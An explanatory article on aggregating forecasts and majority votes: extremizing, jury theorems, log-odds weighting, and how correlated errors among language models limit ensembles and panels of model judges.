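*Log-odds* make the correction easy to calculate. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a probability of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. Separate pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

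Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two analysts each read a different report. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, and the reports are independent given the outcome. Each analyst then forecasts 80%, so their average forecast is also 80%. Someone who had read both reports would add the two forecasts' log-odds, about 1.39 each, to get 2.77, which is a probability of 94%. Extremizing multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, and here a factor of 2 gives the same answer as reading both reports.

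If both analysts read the same report, 80% is already correct, and applying the same factor makes the forecast overconfident. The usual measure of forecast error is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On average, a wrong probability raises the score by the square of its distance from the correct one. Extremizing therefore lowers the expected score by 0.02 when the analysts' information is separate and raises it by 0.02 when they share it. If their information partly overlaps, the right factor lies between 1 and 2.

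The starting probability also matters. Suppose an event starts at 10% and each of two analysts has separate evidence that raises it to 20%. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise it to 36%. The analysts' average is 20%, which is below one half, so pushing it away from one half would lower it to 6% even though both analysts found evidence in favor of the event.

*Platt scaling* is a more general correction that multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, with both numbers fitted to past questions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, show how it relates to extremizing and use it to correct the hedging they find in language models, which might give 60% when 85% would be right. This correction can help a single model as well as an ensemble, so a gain from extremizing doesn't prove that the ensemble's members had different information.

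### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting skill into three components. *Bias* again means systematic error. *Information* is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and *noise* is the variation that doesn't.

They illustrate the difference with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information. Another mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. That forecaster's answers vary just as much, but the variation is noise. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias.

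The forecaster who always says 25% has a Brier score of 0.1875, the one who has seen the first toss scores 0.125, and the one who has seen an unrelated toss scores 0.25. If many forecasters have each seen a different unrelated toss, the score of their average forecast approaches 0.1875. It can't reach 0.125, because none of them has seen the first toss. If they all held the third forecaster's false belief about the coin, the error would remain, because averaging doesn't remove shared bias.

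Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. Each year the researchers named the most accurate 2% *superforecasters* and had them work together.

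All three measures improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which warned people about common biases. According to a summary of the paper in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, teaming greatly reduced noise at every time horizon. It also improved information shortly before an event and reduced bias further ahead. The comparison with superforecasters is harder to interpret because they earned their places rather than being assigned at random, so talent and teamwork both contribute to the difference.

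These gains were in individuals' forecasts, before any averaging. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) later applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also extracted more information and reduced bias, as did more complex statistical methods. Teamwork and averaging therefore have partly the same effect, so averaging a team's forecasts may improve accuracy less than averaging those of people working alone. Team members who have shared evidence also have more information in common, so their average needs less extremizing.

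### Ensembles of language-model forecasters

Early ensembles of language models used simple rules. For the forecasting benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question with three different prompts, then combined the nine probabilities by taking either the median or a geometric mean. The choice of rule can matter when some forecasts are far off. Alur and colleagues report that when members of the public answered the same benchmark's questions, the median of their forecasts scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the median and mean scored almost the same, at 0.111 and 0.112.

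Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster, which runs several AI agents on each question. Each agent searches the news independently and gives a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and produces a combined forecast, which Platt scaling adjusts. The table compares the system's Brier scores with those of OpenAI's o3, which did best in their tests among single models whose training data didn't include the questions.

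| Forecaster | ForecastBench, original (498 questions) | ForecastBench, August 2025 (602 questions) | Prediction markets (1,610 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Public survey, median | 0.145 | 0.151 | – |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.111 | 0.115 | – |
| Market price | – | – | 0.111 |

The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, where the difference wasn't statistically significant, but did worse than the market on the harder set. That set covers 322 markets at five dates each, so it provides less independent evidence than 1,610 separate questions would.

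Some of the lead over o3 comes from better search rather than from combining forecasts. In a separate test on ForecastBench, without the supervisor or Platt scaling, the best search method alone improved the score from 0.123 to about 0.114. If that test used the same questions as the original benchmark, search accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results revealed what had happened after the forecast date.

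As in the combination puzzle, a plain average of the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. A language model supervisor that read all the forecasts, weighed their merits and gave a final probability did substantially worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor did better when its task was to find the source of a disagreement and look up the missing fact. An average can't do this because it uses only the agents' numbers.

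Combining the system with market prices tests more clearly whether different information helps. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, the market price alone scored 0.096 and the system without the price scored 0.085, where lower is better. Adding the price as an input improved the system's score to 0.075, better than either source alone, though the sample was small.

On the harder market questions too, a combination of the system and the market price beat the market alone, even though the system was less accurate than the market. This is consistent with the earlier rule for two unbiased members. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, so giving the system some weight helps whenever the correlation between their errors is below about 0.94.

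## Majority voting: what the jury theorems guarantee

Answers such as "yes" and "no" can't be averaged, so people usually combine them by voting. In 1785 Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be more reliable than any single voter, and that a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Later *jury theorems* relax his premises and help explain why a vote among AI models often fails to beat the best model.

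### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability $p$, greater than one half, of picking the correct answer, and that the voters' errors are independent. The accuracy of a majority vote then rises as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches 100%.

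Three voters reach the correct answer if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For any odd number of voters $n$, the same reasoning gives

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ voters are right. Voters who are right 60% of the time reach 68.3% in a group of five and 73.3% in a group of nine. Voters who are right 80% of the time reach 94.2% and 98.0%.

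Two extra voters change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both of them vote against it. When that happens, the odds that they correct a wrong majority rather than overturn a right one are $p$ to $1-p$, where $p$ is each voter's chance of being right. Larger groups therefore do better when $p$ is above one half and worse when it is below. For example, if three voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

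### When one member is better than the others

Condorcet's voters are all equally accurate, so the theorem doesn't cover a group with one outstanding member. For three independent members with accuracies $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the vote's accuracy is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3.$$

If three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 make errors independently, their majority vote has an accuracy of 0.792, well below the best model's 0.9. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75, the vote reaches 0.8625 and beats the best model's 0.8.

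The vote differs from the best member only when the other two agree against it. They rescue it with probability $(1-p_1)p_2p_3$ and harm it with probability $p_1(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$. The vote wins overall if rescue is more likely than harm, which means that

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \frac{p_3}{1-p_3} > \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

Each fraction is a member's odds of being right. A member with 90% accuracy has odds of 9, while two members with 60% accuracy have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to only 2.25. Two members with 75% accuracy have odds of 3 each, which multiply to 9, so together they match the 90% member.

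Adding more weak members eventually helps, but very slowly. A vote of one member at 90% and two at 60% is right 79.2% of the time. With four members at 60%, accuracy falls to 78.6%. With six it recovers to 79.3%, but the vote needs more than thirty to beat the best member alone. Feld and Grofman, in *Accuracy of group decisions*, note that an average accuracy above chance is enough for the vote's accuracy to approach 100% as the group grows. They add that the practical problem is often whether adding a particular set of people will help.

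### Weighting votes by log-odds

When members of a group differ in ability, it may make sense to give their votes different weights. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Nitzan and Paroush, looks for the best rule for such a group when its members share a goal, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. The paper derives the rule by comparing how likely the votes would be if each possible answer were correct.

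Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that errors are independent. Let $A$ be the members who vote "yes" and $B$ those who vote "no". If "yes" is correct, everyone in $A$ is right and everyone in $B$ is wrong, so these votes have the probability $\prod_{i \in A} p_i \prod_{i \in B}(1-p_i)$. If "no" is correct, the probability is $\prod_{i \in A}(1-p_i)\prod_{i \in B} p_i$. The group should choose "yes" when the first product is larger. Rearranging and taking logarithms turns this into

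$$\sum_{i \in A} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} > \sum_{i \in B} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Each member's best weight is therefore the log-odds that the member is right. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer. If one answer is more likely beforehand, or one kind of mistake is worse, the rule adds a constant to one side. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) covers both these biased rules and the symmetric ones.

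The most accurate member should decide alone when its weight exceeds the sum of the others' weights. For example, a member with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and two members with 60% accuracy have weights of 0.41 each, so the two can never outvote the first. In a group of three, each better than chance, the best rule is either to follow the most accurate member or to take a plain majority, because any two members outweigh the third if the most accurate member's weight is below the sum of the others'.

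Larger groups allow rules between following the best member and taking a plain majority. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider two members with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. One of the two better members alone scores 90.0%, and a plain majority scores 87.7%. Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 92.7% by letting the two better members decide when they agree and a majority of the other three decide when they don't. Weak members can add little even when votes are weighted, though. With one member at 90% and six at 60%, the six should overrule the best member only when they are unanimous, and this adds just 0.1 percentage points to the best member's accuracy.

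*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) treats the members' abilities as random and compares how often following the best member and taking a simple majority vote are each the optimal rule. Under its assumptions, following the best member is optimal far more often, especially in large panels. This doesn't mean the best member is more accurate than the majority on average, and the result is useful only to someone who can tell which member is best.

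Accuracies also have to be estimated. On a test of 100 questions, a model that would score 99 on average might easily score 97, which would lower its weight from 4.6 to 3.5. Majority voting needs no tuning, which Kuncheva and Rodríguez count among its great assets. However, an error in the weights does harm only if it changes which side wins a vote.

### The same accuracies, very different votes

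When errors aren't independent, the members' accuracies say little about the vote's. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three members could each be right on exactly six of ten questions. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right 64.8% of the time. In the best arrangement it is right on nine questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
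|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the worst arrangement it is right on four:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
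| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three members cast 18 correct votes in both tables. A correct majority requires at least two correct votes, so 18 votes can produce one on at most nine questions. The best arrangement reaches nine by placing exactly two correct votes on each. The worst places three on each of four questions and one on each of six others, so the majority is correct on only four. Its coverage is still 100%, compared with 90% for the best arrangement.

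Of the 28 possible arrangements, 12 beat the independent vote, 11 leave the vote at 60%, and five lower it below 60%. Kuncheva and colleagues don't know which of these arrangements are likely in practice. Their later paper, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003), found that the largest improvement requires every pair of members to have the same negative dependence. *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors* (Ruta and Gabrys, 2002) says that negatively correlated members are very unlikely in real classification problems.

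Pairwise correlations don't determine the vote's accuracy either. In the worst table, every pair of members is wrong together on two questions, which gives an error correlation of 0.17. Another of the 28 arrangements has the same accuracies and pairwise correlations, yet its vote is right on eight questions. In that arrangement, all three members miss the same two questions, and no pair misses any others together. The difference follows from the earlier formula for a vote of three. For a given amount of pairwise overlap, the vote does better when the shared errors fall on the same few questions.

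Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated that a majority vote of three members, each 75% accurate and with a pairwise correlation of 0.2, can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. If the members were independent, the vote would be right 84.4% of the time. Kaniovski also found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the vote. The effective number of votes is therefore only a rough guide to how accurate a majority vote will be.

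### Easy and hard questions

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly may be nearly certain to get some right and nearly certain to get others wrong, rather than having a 70% chance on each. Voting makes a group of such models more accurate on questions that most of them get right and less accurate on questions that most get wrong. The table assumes that the models' errors on any given question are independent.

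| Each member's chance of being right | Average accuracy | Vote of three | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 90% on three quarters of questions, 10% on the rest | 70% | 73.6% | 75% |
| 100% on two fifths of questions, 40% on the rest | 64% | 61.1% | 40% |

In the last row, every member is better than chance overall, but adding voters makes the group less accurate. Each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on most of the questions, so a large vote is almost certain to get those questions wrong.

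Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem for such mixtures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as more realistic than Condorcet's. Their theorem requires that a member's chance of being right exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The second row meets this condition, because 90% is more common than 10%, but the third row doesn't. Under this condition, larger groups do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the share of questions on which members are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are at chance.

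### Common causes

Secret ballots prevent voters from copying one another, but they don't make errors independent. If a witness lies convincingly, every juror is likely to be misled in the same way. Two language models that never see each other's answers can likewise make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

Statisticians can restore independence by treating the common causes as fixed. Given the witness's lie, one juror's mistake is little evidence of another's. But a juror who has heard a convincing lie is probably wrong more often than right, so the premise of competence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension: independence is plausible only when the description of the case includes many common causes, and competence only when it includes few. The two premises almost never hold together in realistic decisions, so a theorem that derives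 near-certainty from both offers little reassurance.

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) recounts an extreme case that Dietrich and List studied, in which all voters rely on the same few unreliable sources. Even an enormous electorate can then be no more reliable than those sources.

### What survives correlation

Some of the guarantee still holds if the correlations between members' errors are small. Let $S$ be the share of members who answer correctly and $\bar p$ their average accuracy. As the group grows, the variance of $S$ approaches the mean covariance of the members' errors.

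The vote can fail only if $S$ drops to one half or below, which means missing its mean by at least $\bar p - \tfrac12$. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

$$P(\text{vote fails}) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{(\bar p - \tfrac12)^2}.$$

If the average covariance shrinks toward zero as the group grows, this bound does too. Ladha proved a result of this kind for majority votes in 1992. Pivato extended it to many other voting rules, including plurality, and showed that the condition can hold in social networks that are not too densely connected. It can also hold when voters discuss their views, provided nobody is too influential.

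The bound holds for any pattern of agreement, but it is useful only when error correlations are low. With an average accuracy of 80% and a mean error correlation of 0.05, a very large vote fails on at most 8.9% of questions. At a correlation of 0.25, the bound rises to 44%. The average covariance can fall as an electorate grows, because a new citizen may have little contact with most other voters. There is less reason to expect it to keep falling as language models are added, since a new model may learn from much the same data as the old ones.

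### More than two possible answers

With many possible answers, a plurality vote can succeed even if most members are wrong. Pivato's condition for independent voters is that each must be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, by some minimum margin. If each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 17.5% chance of choosing each of four wrong ones, a large enough vote will almost certainly be right. But if the chance is 40% for the correct answer and 45% for one wrong answer, a large vote will almost certainly be wrong.

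More options also make agreement between members more informative, because two members who err independently are less likely to give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, the members have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If two members agree, their answer wins, and if all three differ, the best member decides. When every wrong answer is equally likely, the vote is right 79.2% of the time with two options, 88.8% with four and 92.0% with ten. Of these, only the vote with ten options beats the best member's 90%.

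The log-odds weight changes accordingly. With $m$ options and evenly spread errors, it becomes

$$w_i = \log\frac{(m-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A model that is right 40% of the time should get a negative weight on yes-or-no questions but a positive one on questions with four options. Common mistakes weaken the advantage of having more options, since models that share a mistake will vote for the same wrong answer.

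### Choosing models whose errors correlate

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) ask which $k$ language models a developer should consult when they can't afford them all. They consider yes-or-no questions and assume the developer combines the answers in the best possible way.

If errors are independent, the $k$ most accurate models are the best choice. The proof shows that a developer can imitate a less accurate model by adding noise to a more accurate one. Suppose one model errs 20% of the time and another 40%. Flipping the first model's answer at random one time in three gives an error rate of 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 40%, the same as the second model's. A developer can therefore do at least as well with the stronger set as with the weaker one.

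For correlated errors, Turkmen and colleagues use a *Gaussian copula*, a model that lets them set each member's accuracy separately from the correlations. Each member $j$ gets a hidden score on each question,

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is shared by all members, $\xi_j$ belongs to member $j$ alone, and both follow the standard bell curve. The member errs when its score falls below a threshold that matches its error rate. A low $U$ represents a question that is hard for everyone. The *latent correlation* $\rho$ applies to the hidden scores and is higher than the correlation of the errors themselves. For members with 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.23.

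Once $U$ is fixed, the members' errors are independent, so a very large vote fails exactly when $U$ is low enough to make each member more likely wrong than right. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For equally accurate members with accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate then approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

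With an accuracy of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.4, the error floor is Φ(−0.84/0.63) = Φ(−1.33), or about 9%. It is 0.4% at a latent correlation of 0.1 and 17% at 0.8. The formula quantifies Dietrich and Spiekermann's ceiling on accuracy, and no other way of combining the answers can lower the error floor.

With unequal correlations, the most accurate models may no longer be the best set. Turkmen and colleagues measure the value of a new model by *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another, in bits. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_j$ the new model's answer and $E_j$ a marker for whether it errs, with $X_S$ and $E_S$ the same quantities for the models already chosen. If errors don't depend on whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", the new model adds

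$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S).$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes answers that the other models already predict. The third has a plus sign, so dependence between errors can itself increase the total.

The worst arrangement of three members shows why. If its ten questions are yes-or-no questions, the members are right whenever they all agree, and the lone dissenter is right whenever they split. A rule that follows the dissenter whenever there is one would therefore answer all ten correctly, while a majority vote gets four. Member 3 provides only 0.03 bits of information alone, but once the other two have answered it adds 0.03 − 0.05 + 0.97 = 0.95 bits, almost all of it from the third term. Shapley and Grofman showed that such rules can beat a majority vote under some correlations. The rules are useful only if the pattern holds on new questions, and these ten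 questions can't establish that it does.

### How much better selection helped

In practice, Turkmen and colleagues choose a set by starting with the most informative model and repeatedly adding the one that contributes the most new information. They combine the answers with a lookup table. For each pattern of "yes" and "no" from the chosen models, the table returns whichever answer was more often correct in a set of labeled examples.

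They tested this greedy method on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), using 12 or 13 models for each. They turned every exam question into two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and told the models to reply in one word without reasoning. Each result averages 30 evaluations, each with a different random split of the data, using 80% to choose models and build the table and 20% for scoring. The results table gives error rates in percent for the group size at which the greedy method did best.

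| Method | MedMCQA (5 models) | MMLU (6 models) | IMDB (6 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1 | 15.1 | 3.5 |
| Most accurate models, lookup table | 17.0 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| Most accurate models, plain vote | 17.0 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Greedy choice, lookup table | 16.3 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| All models, lookup table | 18.8 | 17.1 | 4.1 |

On MedMCQA, the greedy method added models from other companies to two strong OpenAI models, while ranking by accuracy alone chose four OpenAI models in a row. A version without the formula's third term favored diversity with too little regard for accuracy. It picked models with 66% and 67% accuracy early on, and its lookup table never beat the best single model on MedMCQA.

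The gain is real but small. The greedy choice makes about eight fewer errors per 1,000 statements than the best single model on MedMCQA, ten fewer on MMLU and two fewer on IMDB, but it uses five or six times as many model calls. On MMLU, having the six most accurate models vote removes about half of the greedy choice's lead over them. Results on the two exam tests also varied between evaluations by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, about as much as the gain. The method also needs many correct labels, roughly 6,700 on MedMCQA.

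Consulting every model was worse than consulting only the best one on all three tests. Part of the reason is that 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns, and many of the patterns in the lookup table are rare in the labeled examples. But log-odds weighting, which needs only one number per model, also did worse than the best model when it used all 12, with error rates of 18.2% on MedMCQA and 16.1% on MMLU. The error floor is 18.6% for equally accurate models with MedMCQA's average accuracy of 74.6% and average latent correlation of 0.55, so even an unlimited number of such models would make more errors than the best single model did.

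## Correlated errors among language models, and panels of model judges

The error floor for a large vote depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate, so anyone using a panel of language models to judge answers or label data needs to know this correlation. Researchers measure how alike models' errors are in several ways, and different measures can rank the same pairs of models in opposite orders.

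### Three measures of shared errors

The error correlation measures whether two models are wrong on the same questions, but on multiple-choice questions they can both be wrong and give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at the questions that both models miss and counts how often the two wrong answers match. With four options, two models that picked their wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

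Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. In its simplest form it starts from $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Independent models would also agree sometimes. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and each question has $m$ options, their expected agreement is

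$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers matching wrong answers. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answer. If the models give a probability for each option, $c_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The average probability on the correct option also replaces accuracy. A shift in probability from 49% to 51%, which can flip a model's top answer, then barely changes the score.

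In a hypothetical example, four models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The first two miss the same 40 questions but never give the same wrong answer. The other two both miss only 16 questions, the number expected if their errors were independent, but give the same wrong answer on all 16.

| | Error correlation | Agreement when both err | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1.00 | 0% | 0.32 |
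| Second pair | 0.00 | 100% | 0.18 |

Which pair is more alike depends on how the models are used. In a plurality vote with a third model, the second pair can outvote a correct third model on 16 questions, and the first pair on none. But the first pair has lower coverage, because both of its models fail on 40 questions instead of 16. Yes-or-no verdicts have only one wrong answer, so two judges that err on the same question always agree, and the error correlation is the more useful figure.

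### The effective number of votes

The rule of thumb for the effective number of votes follows from the earlier formula for the variance of an average. If the errors of $k$ judges each have variance $v$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the share of judges that err on a question has variance $v\,[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$. For $m$ independent judges, that variance would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives $m = k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $k$ grows. With a correlation of 0.25, ten judges are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above four. The statistician Leslie Kish used the formula for survey samples in 1965, and *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived the limit for experts who share information.

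A panel worth two independent votes may be no more accurate than a single judge. If two independent judges are each right with probability $p$ and toss a coin when they disagree, their joint verdict is right with probability $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$.

A single average also hides what kinds of errors the judges make. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three language tasks for which many people had labeled every item. When answers were counted only as right or wrong, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, depending on the task. When the aim was to reproduce how people's labels were divided, the same answers were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. Measured by the variety of the models' error patterns, they were worth 4.2 to 6.5.

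The last figure is the highest because errors can vary in many ways without canceling when averaged. Li and colleagues construct two panels of four judges, all with equally large errors, and the more varied panel's squared error is 25% higher. An effective size means little unless its purpose is clear. For a panel that votes on right answers, the lowest of these figures is the relevant one.

### Why separately built systems fail together

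Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. The method protects against faults only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs,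 eight versions failed.

Some of the students made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Other versions contained unrelated mistakes that showed up on the same awkward inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* why even unrelated mistakes would coincide. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$, a measure of how difficult that input is. Two programs written with no contact both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this is

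$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would appear. When inputs differ in difficulty, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though none was copied from another.

The effect can be large. In an earlier example, each model had a 90% chance of answering correctly on three quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, so each erred on 30% overall. If their errors were independent, two models would both err on 9% of questions, but because difficulty varies, both err on 21%. The error correlation is 0.57, and no number of such models is equivalent to more than 1.75 independent votes.

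In this model, how difficult an input is depends on the kind of system being built. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by two different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance, and it is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. To reduce joint failures, a developer needs systems that have difficulty with different inputs. Language models from separate companies may not meet this condition, because the companies train similar designs on much the same text.

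### How alike language models' errors are

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors on two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the second covered 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

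Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers. But some pairs of models agreed far more often than tempting answers alone would suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions on the second leaderboard and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, though neither company had announced any link between the models.

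On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company gave the same answer on about 7 percentage points more of the questions both got wrong, and so did two models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on these questions. With the other factors held fixed, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 5 points more of them than two average models on the first leaderboard, and 13.5 points more on the second.

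Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models derived from one another wouldn't distort the result. On both tests, the more accurate models had more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to be fully explained by good models missing only the hard ones. Goel and colleagues did not establish the cause.

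If the trend continues, a panel of the strongest models will gain less from voting than a panel of weaker ones. The stronger panel may still be more accurate, but its models will share more of their remaining errors.

### Judges that favor similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores a single judge gives. Suppose a judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own answer and wrong otherwise. A candidate then gets credit for repeating the judge's errors and loses credit for being right where the judge is wrong, so a perfect candidate scores 80% if the judge is 80% accurate.

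Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most of all those from the judge's own company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. Such a judge understates the differences between candidates and can't identify a model that has become more accurate than it is.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark a range of models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

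Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for the candidates' accuracy. The result is observational, and it need not reflect a preference for the judge's own style, since a judge that makes the same mistake as a candidate will accept its answer. Similarity also matters when one model learns from another's labels, which Goel and colleagues tested separately.

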